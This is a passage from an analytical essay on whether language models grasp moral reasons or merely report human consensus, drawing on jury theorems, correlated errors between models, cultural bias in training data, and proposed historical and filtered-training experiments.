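On the pessimistic reading, models have only learned to sound moral, and small changes to the tests reveal this. On the optimistic reading, which Lazar and Zhu defend, models already analyse single cases about as well as experts, and poor scores are mostly due to flaws in the tests. Lazar also co-authored some of the more pessimistic findings.

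Much of the disagreement is about which task shows what a model can do. Chiu and colleagues graded what models brought up when thinking about a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar told models to list everything a good answer should contain, which prompts them to look for considerations they might otherwise leave out. The checklist is better for finding out what a model knows, but what a model mentions unprompted matters more to a woman asking for advice about a letter, because she doesn't request a checklist.

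The researchers also differ in what they compare a model with, which may be a philosopher's checklist, an ordinary person's answer, the typical adult's stage of reasoning, or the same model's answer to another version of the question. Only a comparison between versions of a case can show what a verdict depends on. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for mostly checking whether models match human judgements on curated cases, which a model that only reported consensus could do perfectly.

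The models did worst in the comparisons between versions. Llama 2 7B changed its choices when only the labels changed, and the choices of much more capable models failed to track a reason as it grew stronger. Defenders of the testimony view can fairly cite this, since a system that had only absorbed what people say about moral considerations might list them well but apply them unevenly. But first-hand judgement can be uneven too. People's verdicts on the runaway trolley also shift with the wording, and few would conclude that those people have no moral judgement of their own. The experiments did not give the ladder test to people, so we can't tell how much less coherent the models were.

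Developers have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the six models Kilov and colleagues tested were current in early 2025. Every size of GPT-5.4 was more coherent when given time to reason, which gives some reason to expect better results from models that reason for longer before answering. But the Mini version was more coherent than the standard one, so a more capable model may not be more coherent.

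## Whether many testifiers together can be right more often than one

Even if the testimony view is right, and a chatbot that tells the woman to open her letter only passes on what people have said, its advice could be better than any one person's. The argument for that view ended with the premise that testimony has no more authority than its sources, which could mean each source alone or all of them together. If thirty of forty villagers say "open it", that is presumably better evidence than one villager's word. How much better depends on how often villagers are right and on why they agree.

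### Condorcet's theorem

A jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority of voters is more likely to be right than a single voter. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the original one in 1785. He assumed that there are two options, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it. He also assumed that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. On these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 1.

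For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. So the majority is right with probability 0.648, a little higher than the 0.6 for one voter.

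| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |

As the group grows, the share of right votes settles close to *p*, each person's chance of being right. The majority of a large enough group is therefore very likely to be right if *p* is even slightly above one half, and very likely to be wrong if *p* is even slightly below it.

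The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right, once the votes are in, as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where *d* is the margin between the two sides. With *p* = 0.7, a majority with a margin of two, such as 8–6, is right with probability 0.845, whatever the total number of voters. A majority of one in a crowd of a million and one would therefore be no more likely to be right than a single voter. Such a close vote would also be very unlikely, because if a million independent voters each had a 0.6 chance of being right, between 59.8% and 60.2% of them would almost always vote correctly. When a large group divides 52 to 48 on a moral question, at least one of the assumptions has probably failed.

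### Voters who share influences

Independence is usually the condition that fails. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann warn that votes aren't necessarily independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Votes can also have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts, and even noise or heat in the room where people decide. Two villagers who have never met may both think that the dead punish broken promises because both grew up hearing the same sermon. If one is wrong, the sermon was probably misleading, so the other is more likely to be wrong as well.

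Suppose 101 voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, but half the time they all copy one leader, whose chance is also 0.6. The majority is right with probability 0.6 when they copy the leader and 0.98 when they vote independently, which averages to 0.79.

The result is worse if each voter decides separately whether to copy. Karge (2026) analyses this version in *Bridging Dependence*. If each voter copies half the time, a voter is right with probability 0.8 when the leader is right and 0.3 when the leader is wrong. The majority then follows the leader almost every time and is right with probability 0.60, no better than one person. Karge proves that the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying rate, here 0.25. In the version where everyone copies at once, the correlation is 0.5, yet the group does better. The average correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how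 accurate a majority is. Karge's threshold implies that, with these numbers, the majority of a very large crowd is still almost certain to be right if each voter copies less than one time in six.

A common rule of thumb converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where *r* is the average correlation, so a million voters with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that this equivalence covers only how closely the share of right votes clusters around its average. A large enough majority will still be right if shared causes sometimes lower everyone's chance of being right but never below one half, whereas if they sometimes push everyone's chance below one half, the majority will get those cases wrong however many people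 vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann developed their own theorem in response to this problem. They point out that Condorcet's assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Votes are independent only if we hold their common causes fixed, but under some of those causes, such as a misleading sermon, most people will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that circumstances that favour the truth are more common than equally strong ones that mislead. On this assumption, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but no group becomes infallible.

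For example, suppose that on 70% of moral questions people's shared upbringing gives each of them a 0.6 chance of being right, and on the other 30% it gives them a 0.4 chance. One person will be right on 54% of all the questions. The majority view among 101 people will be right on about 69%, and adding more people can't raise this above 70%. The average correlation between two people's votes is only about 0.03. So condensed testimony can be valuable, even though it can't correct errors that most people's upbringing encourages.

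### Right answers and moral competence

Jury theorems need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that this answer need not be the kind of fact that moral realists believe in. But a theorem about the majority's reliability adds nothing if the simplest relativism is true, and under Street's constructivism the right answer for the woman depends on her own values. Some jury theorems cover voters who each judge what is right for themselves, but at best these show that the majority will find what is right for most voters, which may not be right for her.

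If there is a correct answer, people also have to be more likely than not to find it. The votes alone don't show whether they are. Suppose 720 of 1,000 people would open the letter. That is the expected result if opening it is correct and each person has a 0.72 chance of being right, but also if opening it is wrong and each has a 0.28 chance. A good record on easy moral questions would be only modest evidence about this one, because people can be better than chance over a wide range of questions and worse than chance on a narrow group, such as criminal cases in which a liar makes a good witness.

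According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund thinks Condorcet's theorem is "too shaky a basis" for defending democracy, and he mainly objects to its assumption about competence. One of his worries concerns very specific answers. Perhaps the woman should open the letter, but only with her brother present, and should give the court only the page that clears the prisoner. If a hundred people are asked whether exactly that is right, most will say no, even if it is. This is less damaging if *p* is an average over many questions, because such precise proposals are seldom right, so people who reject them are usually correct. But good advice is often precise, and a yes-or-no vote on a precise proposal is a bad way to find it.

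For long periods, most free people in slaveholding societies accepted slavery. If slavery was wrong, their chance of being right about it was below one half, so asking more of them would have made a wrong majority more likely. Their errors were also not independent, because people who profited from slavery, or lived among those who did, heard the same justifications from childhood.

The majority's verdict also depends on who is asked. Imagine a town of 60 free and 40 enslaved people, in which 30% of the free and 95% of the enslaved think slavery is wrong. Then 56 of the 100 people condemn slavery, but only 18 of the 60 free people do. A poll that left out the enslaved, who have the most to lose, would wrongly report that most of the town doesn't condemn slavery. Polling more free people from other towns wouldn't help.

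A crowd can make one terrible error and still be right on average, as Dietrich and Spiekermann's weaker assumption allows. But the woman needs to know whether it is right about her own question. Majorities seem most likely to go wrong where the people polled have an interest in the answer, or where the people who would suffer are outsiders. Few people who write about family promises have been in prison for a crime they didn't commit, which is some reason to distrust them here.

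### A corpus is not an electorate

Training text also leaves people out. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared language models' answers to psychological tests with answers from people in many countries. The models' answers were most like those of people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell as a population's cultural distance from those societies grew, with a correlation of −0.70. These models are old now, but the likely cause remains, since people who can't read or have no internet access leave little text to collect.

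Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, later put questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, to five models, including GPT-4, Llama-3 and Qwen. They measured how close the answers were to those of WEIRD countries and, separately, whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. They were right to keep these measures apart, because a model could move closer to the world's average opinion on, say, whether husbands should make the decisions while moving further from the truth.

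Some writers are also counted many times. If 500 local newspapers print the same columnist's advice to leave the letter shut, a model may be trained on it 500 times. Developers commonly remove near-identical pages, but they can't easily remove text by readers who repeat the columnist's view in their own words. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that followers who accept whatever a leader says add no evidence to his word. If a disciple would repeat the leader's claim whether it was true or false, hearing her repeat it shouldn't change your confidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. For example, it could fail if a follower chose her leader carefully, because her choice would then be some evidence that he deserves to be followed, though text seldom shows which followers chose carefully.

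Even with a perfect sample of independent writers, a model learns the distribution of their answers rather than taking a majority vote. If 720 of 1,000 writers answer "open it", a model that predicts the text well gives that answer a probability of about 0.72. Sampling from those probabilities amounts to picking a writer at random, so the reply is only as likely to be right as a single writer's, however many writers there were, and it loses the advantage that Condorcet proved for majority votes.

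Recovering it requires making the model favour the more common answer. The simplest way is to ask many times and take the most frequent reply. Another is to lower the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, turning 0.72 into about 0.87.

Post-training probably also narrows the range of answers a model gives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that code written by a model varied less than the code in its training set, and that the effect was stronger in models trained on human feedback. If moral verdicts behave the same way, it matters which answer they converge on. Training that favours the most common answer in the text would produce something like a majority vote, while training that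 favours what raters like would produce something closer to a vote of the raters, who may share many influences.

According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a notice from Lazar's research group, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give enough justification for a model's verdicts on moral questions where reasonable people disagree.

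A developer might try to do better by giving more weight to better judges. If votes are independent, the best rule weights voters by competence and gives a negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. But deciding who is a competent moral judge already takes moral judgement. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* similarly concludes that combining people's opinions can't avoid deep normative commitments. Estlund grants that some people may be better judges than others, but thinks that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. His objection has less force here, because he was objecting to rule by experts and the woman is free to ignore the chatbot, but finding the experts is just as difficult in practice.

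### Counting reasons instead of verdicts

People who reach the wrong verdict may still have most of what they need to reach the right one. Suppose "open it" follows from two true claims, that an innocent person's freedom can outweigh a serious promise and that promises to the dead bind no more strongly than promises to the living. Suppose also that each of 101 people has a 0.7 chance of accepting each claim, independently of the other claim and of the other people. If each person says "open it" only when they accept both claims, each will say so with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and a majority will say so only about 42% of the time. If the same people were polled on each claim separately, both claims would win a majority more than 99.9% of the time.

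Philosophers call this way of polling a premise-based procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether to use it depends roughly on whether people are better judges of the premises or of the conclusion. People who can't say what is wrong with an act may still recognise that it is wrong. Still, the procedure shows how a model could give better verdicts than most of the people it learned from. The model has read far more about promises, death and prison separately than about letters like this one, and might combine the common opinions on each into a verdict that goes against what most people say about the letter.

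Arguments can do more than add to a tally. Suppose ninety-nine villagers say "leave it shut", and one says that the mother had no right to ask for the promise, because evidence that would free an innocent man was never hers to hide. If that is a good argument, it is just as good when only one person makes it, but a tally would record it as one vote in a hundred.

Discussion can also change people's minds, which makes their votes less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it still usually improves judgement, because it gives each person more information. They allow that it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people copy whoever spoke first. A model's training text is full of such discussion.

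But a defender of the testimony view can't easily claim this advantage. To benefit from the villager's argument, a model would have to recognise that it is better than the arguments around it. If the model can do that by following the argument's reasoning about the mother and the prisoner, its verdict no longer rests only on what people say, and the testimony view is false of it. If it can't, it has to rely on how often an argument appears and how people respond to it, and those responses are more testimony. They may be better testimony than votes on the verdict, since people can sometimes see that an argument is good before they are ready to accept its conclusion, but they have the same common causes. An argument that offended nearly everyone in a slaveholding town would have had few favourable replies.

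### Several models as a jury

The woman could ask several chatbots and go with the majority. This would be sensible if different companies' models erred independently. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using two collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In the other, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

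Models from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. A second model's opinion may therefore add less when the models are more accurate.

Kohli measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of combining models' votes. Nine models from seven families judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent models with the same individual error patterns. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one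 would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

More recent work has found much the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

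Voting sometimes improves accuracy. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), researchers had one model classify speakers at city council meetings in three different ways, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. The majority of the three reached 87.7%. With independent errors it would have reached about 94%, so correlated errors removed most of the gain, but not all.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for moral questions, because using a human majority as the answer key, as Kohli did, would count every departure from consensus as an error. But if models share errors about Colombian law and about whether one sentence follows from another, they probably share errors about promises too. The woman who hears "open it" from nine chatbots should be a little more confident than if one had said it, and much less confident than if she had heard it from nine strangers who had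 all read different books.

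## How a grasp of moral truth could be told apart from a report of consensus

If nine people in ten would tell the woman to open her letter, and a chatbot tells her the same, she can't tell from its advice whether it weighed the prisoner's freedom against her promise or only passed on the common answer. If the chatbot tells her to leave the letter shut, it isn't reporting what most people think. But nobody has an answer key to show whether it noticed something the nine people missed or made a mistake.

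Scores for agreement with human opinion don't help, because models that agree with the majority equally often can differ widely in how often they are right. (On the simplest relativism a poll could settle a group's basic standards, so the difficulty arises mainly on theories that allow a whole consensus to be wrong.)

### What mathematicians can check

Mathematicians face a similar question about models trained on human writing, and they can often answer it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a large set of results from an unreleased model. The set covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). For many of the proofs, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

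Only the checked results count for much here. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics, and that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 of the 372 problems.

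Lean certifies a proof only of the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. For example, Lean's subtraction on the counting numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5, so a formula can mean one thing on paper and another in code. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, though Hansen thinks it does solve the problem.

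A smaller batch from August is a clearer case. OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been unsolved for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. Models have also contradicted what mathematicians expected. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often points can lie exactly one unit apart. In late October the company announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can run. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was correct. If the disproof holds, that consensus was wrong, and experts agree on how to check the disproof.

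So learning from text doesn't confine a system to repeating it. An opponent of the testimony view shouldn't claim much more than that, because these models probably didn't learn from text alone. Ettinger and colleagues rewarded their model for mathematical answers that passed a check, and OpenAI presumably does something similar. The checks may therefore have helped the models go beyond their sources, as well as letting people confirm that they did. Developers of a moral adviser can't use such a check to train it or to confirm that it has gone beyond its sources.

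Somebody could write the woman's problem in Lean. If the premises are that an innocent person's freedom outweighs any promise to the dead, that this man is innocent, and that only the letter can free him, Lean would confirm that the conclusion "she should open it" follows. It would also confirm that the opposite conclusion follows from the premise that promises to the dying must always be kept. Mathematicians start from unproved axioms too, but they largely agree on which ones to use, whereas people who disagree about the letter usually disagree about the premises.

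Without a checker, readers have to judge an argument by its writing. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, calls some of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts AI rubbish and says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Any of them with a sound certificate is still correct. Moral arguments have no such certificates, so readers may dismiss a good one that is badly written and give a fluent one more credit than it deserves.

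### A model whose reading stops in 1700

Researchers could get part of the missing answer key from history by training a model only on text written before 1700, when most writers accepted slavery, and asking it about slavery. If the model argued that slavery was wrong, it wouldn't be repeating the majority view in its sources, and it couldn't have learned this from the abolitionist movement, which came later.

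A model with an early training cut-off that condemned slavery might still be reporting a minority view. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery contrary to nature, so that opinion would be in the model's training data. The researchers would have to look for such passages and judge whether the model's argument went beyond them. They would also have to keep later text out of the training data, which is hard because a digital copy of a book from 1650 may include an editor's introduction from 1950.

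A single success would prove little, because a model that contradicts its sources often enough will sometimes anticipate later opinion by luck. Suppose it departs from the majority of its sources on 40 questions, and later generations come round to its answer on eight. If later generations overturned the old majority on a fifth of all such questions, a model that departed at random would have done about as well. Researchers would therefore need to publish every departure, including those that look like mistakes. Full reporting matters less in mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and the thousands of failures don't make a checked proof any less correct.

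Counting later opinion as the right answer also assumes that opinion has improved. Hardly anybody will object to that assumption about slavery, but on sexual morality or the treatment of animals, a critic could reasonably say that the experiment only measures whether the model moves toward the views people now happen to hold.

*ProgressGym* (2024), a project by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, comes closest to supplying models for such an experiment. It has 18 historical models covering nine centuries of text. But the researchers made them by further training modern models on each century's writing, so the eighteenth-century model had already been trained on text about abolition. This suits their purpose of developing systems that can follow and anticipate changes in human values, but it can't show that a model would have reached those changes unaided.

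### A model that never read a moral verdict

A more direct test of the testimony view would delete every statement that an act is right or wrong from the pretraining text, keeping the court reports, memoirs and histories. Researchers would then teach the model the word "wrong" from a few dozen uncontroversial examples, such as robbing a blind man, and ask it about unfamiliar cases like the letter. If it sorted these cases sensibly and changed its answers when the facts changed, it could hardly have learned how facts bear on verdicts from millions of other people's verdicts.

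Moral opinions would be hard to filter out of the training text, because people seldom keep them in separate sentences. A newspaper report that includes "the victim" or "he betrayed his partner" already contains a moral judgement. So does a novel in which a man apologises for forgetting his daughter's birthday, since the apology implies that he had a duty to remember it. A filter that deleted all such passages would leave very little writing about people, and a model trained on what remained might fail the test because it had learned too little about human life.

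Even a filter that only had to catch explicit verdicts would miss many. If the 5.9 trillion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues drew on contain one explicit verdict per 10,000 tokens, they contain 590 million in all. A filter that caught 99.9% of them would miss 590,000, hundreds of times as many as Delphi needed to match most of its crowd workers' labels. The few dozen examples that teach the word are also testimony, so the model would have to go far beyond them to show a grasp of moral truth.

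If a model sorted the cases sensibly, that would count strongly against the idea that models depend on other people's verdicts. It would be weaker evidence that the model had found moral truths, because the researchers would use their own moral opinions to decide what counts as sensible.

### Departures from majority opinion

Departures from what most people think are much easier to find, and researchers have measured them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) had 21 models rate how wrong 116 short scenes were, from 0 to 4. In one scene an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and in another a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes in a 2015 study.

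The models roughly agreed with the Americans about which kinds of wrong are worse. On average, though, they judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave answers further from the human ones.

Growing moral insight might produce this pattern, but so would more thorough post-training of newer models. Kirgis found that models clustered by company, which suggests that the developers influenced the result. The models moved in broadly the same direction, away from loyalty and authority, but that could happen without any insight if companies hire similar staff and reward similar answers. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty gap may come from training in honesty, since being loyal to an employer or a friend often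 means keeping quiet. The study can't show which stage of training produced the gaps, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary. The human ratings were also about a decade old, so part of the gap might be a change in public opinion.

The study also did not find reasoned departures from consensus. The models gave a number first and could add a comment afterwards, so there is no evidence that a reason determined the number.

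bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found a different trend with size. They gave 52 models self-driving-car dilemmas like those in Takemoto's earlier study, calculated nine preferences from each model's choices, and compared them with the preferences of people who had faced similar dilemmas. They combined the nine gaps into a single distance by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on every preference would be at a distance of 0.9, which was the median for commercial models. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance.

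The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because one covers choices about crashes and the other covers ratings of everyday rudeness and disloyalty, and their human samples differed too. The newer GPT-4o models were also slightly further from people than GPT-4 in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study. But anyone who cites Kirgis to show that better models move away from human opinion has to explain why they don't do so everywhere.

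Many models in the crash study had the same preferences as people, only stronger. For sparing humans over animals, GPT-4 scored above 0.9 and people scored 0.6. A score of 0.6 means that people chose to spare the humans roughly 80% of the time, while 0.9 means about 95%. A system that gave the majority's answer nearly every time would produce this difference. So a model can be some distance from human opinion by the study's measure while agreeing with the majority on every question.

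Other gaps are harder to describe as exaggerations, but they look no more like insight. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured a car's passengers over pedestrians, with a score of −0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by the same amount, though the moral claims of pedestrians had not changed. Either the new training altered the model's preference, or the model responded differently to the question format, which included the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels that Oh and Demberg showed to distort such results.

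Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found a similar dependence on model version in two GPT-3.5 models, which are now very old. Both were much more likely to approve of sacrificing someone when the act was indirect, like diverting a trolley, than when it was direct, like pushing a man off a bridge. The gap was far larger in the later version than in the earlier one, and small among the 30 people who answered the same questions.

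Developers' choices can therefore explain a departure from consensus. A company picks the examples for fine-tuning, hires the raters and writes the principles, and Bhatia and colleagues showed how quickly a different set of examples can change a model's stance. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer answers that put honesty first. Its model might then tell the woman that keeping the letter hidden would be dishonest, even though most people side with the mother. The model might give a good reason, but its confidence in honesty would have come from the instruction to the raters.

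Researchers could test where a model's departure from consensus comes from by giving the same base model several different kinds of post-training. A departure that appeared after only one of them would probably come from the developer's choices. One that appeared after all of them might come from the pretraining text, since educated people in rich countries wrote a disproportionately large share of it. To count as evidence of grasp, a departure would also need reasons that pass the tests of sensitivity and coherence, and a conclusion that no large group of writers already held. None of these studies checked for all of this or tested the most capable models now available.

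### Models trained on different traditions

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence of moral truth if they had been trained on writing from different cultures. One could be trained only on classical Chinese texts, another on medieval Arabic ones and a third on European writing in Latin. If all three gave the answer that the woman should open the letter, and for similar reasons, that answer would be less likely to be a peculiarity of one culture.

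Agreement among three models, each trained on a different moral tradition, is easy to overrate as evidence. If each model has a 0.6 chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then three that agree are right with probability 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 0.77. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the traditions borrowed heavily from each other. Arabic scholars, for example, translated the same Greek philosophers that Latin writers read. All three traditions were also the work of people, mostly men with enough standing to be literate, who shared whatever biases such people have. A prejudice against outsiders would probably appear in all of them.

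Agreement between the models would be stronger evidence of moral grasp where writers in the different traditions disagreed. If most of the Chinese texts put obedience to parents first and most of the Latin ones didn't, yet the models trained on them reached the same verdict on the letter after working through the arguments, then something other than the majority opinion in each set of texts must have caused the agreement. It might be good reasons, but it might also be a shared design, since engineers tend to build models alike, or shared post-training, if the researchers gave all the models the same raters. Commercial chatbots can't provide even a weak version of this evidence, because they learn from overlapping text and share many errors.

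### Arguments that change informed people's minds

A model could also offer an argument that nobody has made before, and informed people who held the opposite view might accept it after thinking it through. Reformers have usually succeeded this way. People wouldn't need to trust the model, because they could examine the argument themselves.

Persuasion by itself doesn't prove that a moral verdict is true. Landes and colleagues found that people moved towards a chatbot's advice even without good reasons. Garcia and colleagues had 230 people read short answers to moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by the two GPT-3.5 models, without telling them which was which. For direct sacrifices, such as pushing the man, participants agreed more with the models' answers. Yet in every kind of scenario they agreed less with the answers they believed a machine had written. The researchers didn't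 assign these beliefs, so some participants may have decided that an answer came from a machine because they disliked it. Either way, their agreement depended on something besides the reasons in the answers.

A careful experiment would hide who wrote the argument, let participants read the best replies to it, and ask for their views again some months later, when the effect of the style has worn off. It would also have the model argue equally hard for the opposite conclusion. If the model could persuade people in one group to open the letter and equally many in another to leave it shut, the experiment would have measured only its skill at persuasion. The participants should include people whom the conclusion affects, just as a poll on slavery has to include the enslaved.

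Mathematicians can accept a proof that no person has fully followed if a checker has confirmed it. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A Lean certificate could eventually settle whether the proof is right, even for people who never read it, but no certificate could do the same for an equally long argument that the woman should leave an innocent man in prison. Anyone who accepted that conclusion without following the argument would be deferring to the model, and a moral argument is useful as evidence that a model grasps moral truth only if people can see for themselves why it is convincing.

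A doubter could still reply that the argument may have come from some forgotten book in the training data. If that data is public, researchers could search it. If they found the argument there, it would be just as good, but it would no longer be evidence of the model's own judgement.

### Which evidence would move a doubter most

A fair-minded doubter might think there is a 10% chance that some model grasps moral reasons and doesn't merely report opinion. How much a test result should change her mind depends on how much likelier a model that grasps reasons is to produce it than one that doesn't. If it is six times as likely, her 10% should rise to 40%, but if it is only one and a half times as likely, it should rise to about 14%. Nobody knows the real ratios, but we can say roughly which would be large.

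1. The model with an early cut-off should move her most, provided that the researchers kept later text out, published every departure, and found that it anticipated later opinion much more often than chance. A mere reporter of opinion before 1700 would seldom do that, least of all with arguments that later reformers also found convincing.

2. Arguments that change informed people's minds come next. They should do more than anything else to persuade her of the particular conclusion, since she can judge the reasons for herself. They would move her less about the model, which might have put the argument together from what others had written without being able to tell it from a bad one.

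3. The model that never read a verdict would come first if anyone could build it, because the testimony view predicts that it should fail. Since some verdicts would certainly get through the filter, she could usually blame them for its success.

4. Agreement between models from different traditions should move her a little, and rather more where the traditions themselves disagree. She has ordinary explanations for most of it, including shared sources and shared human biases.

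5. Departures from majority opinion should move her least. A developer can produce one by changing a few thousand examples, and the departures that Kirgis and bin Ahmad and Takemoto measured are about as likely from a model that absorbed its developer's preferences as from one that saw further than the public. A departure with a good argument behind it deserves more weight, but the way to find out whether the argument is good is to show it to informed people who disagree.
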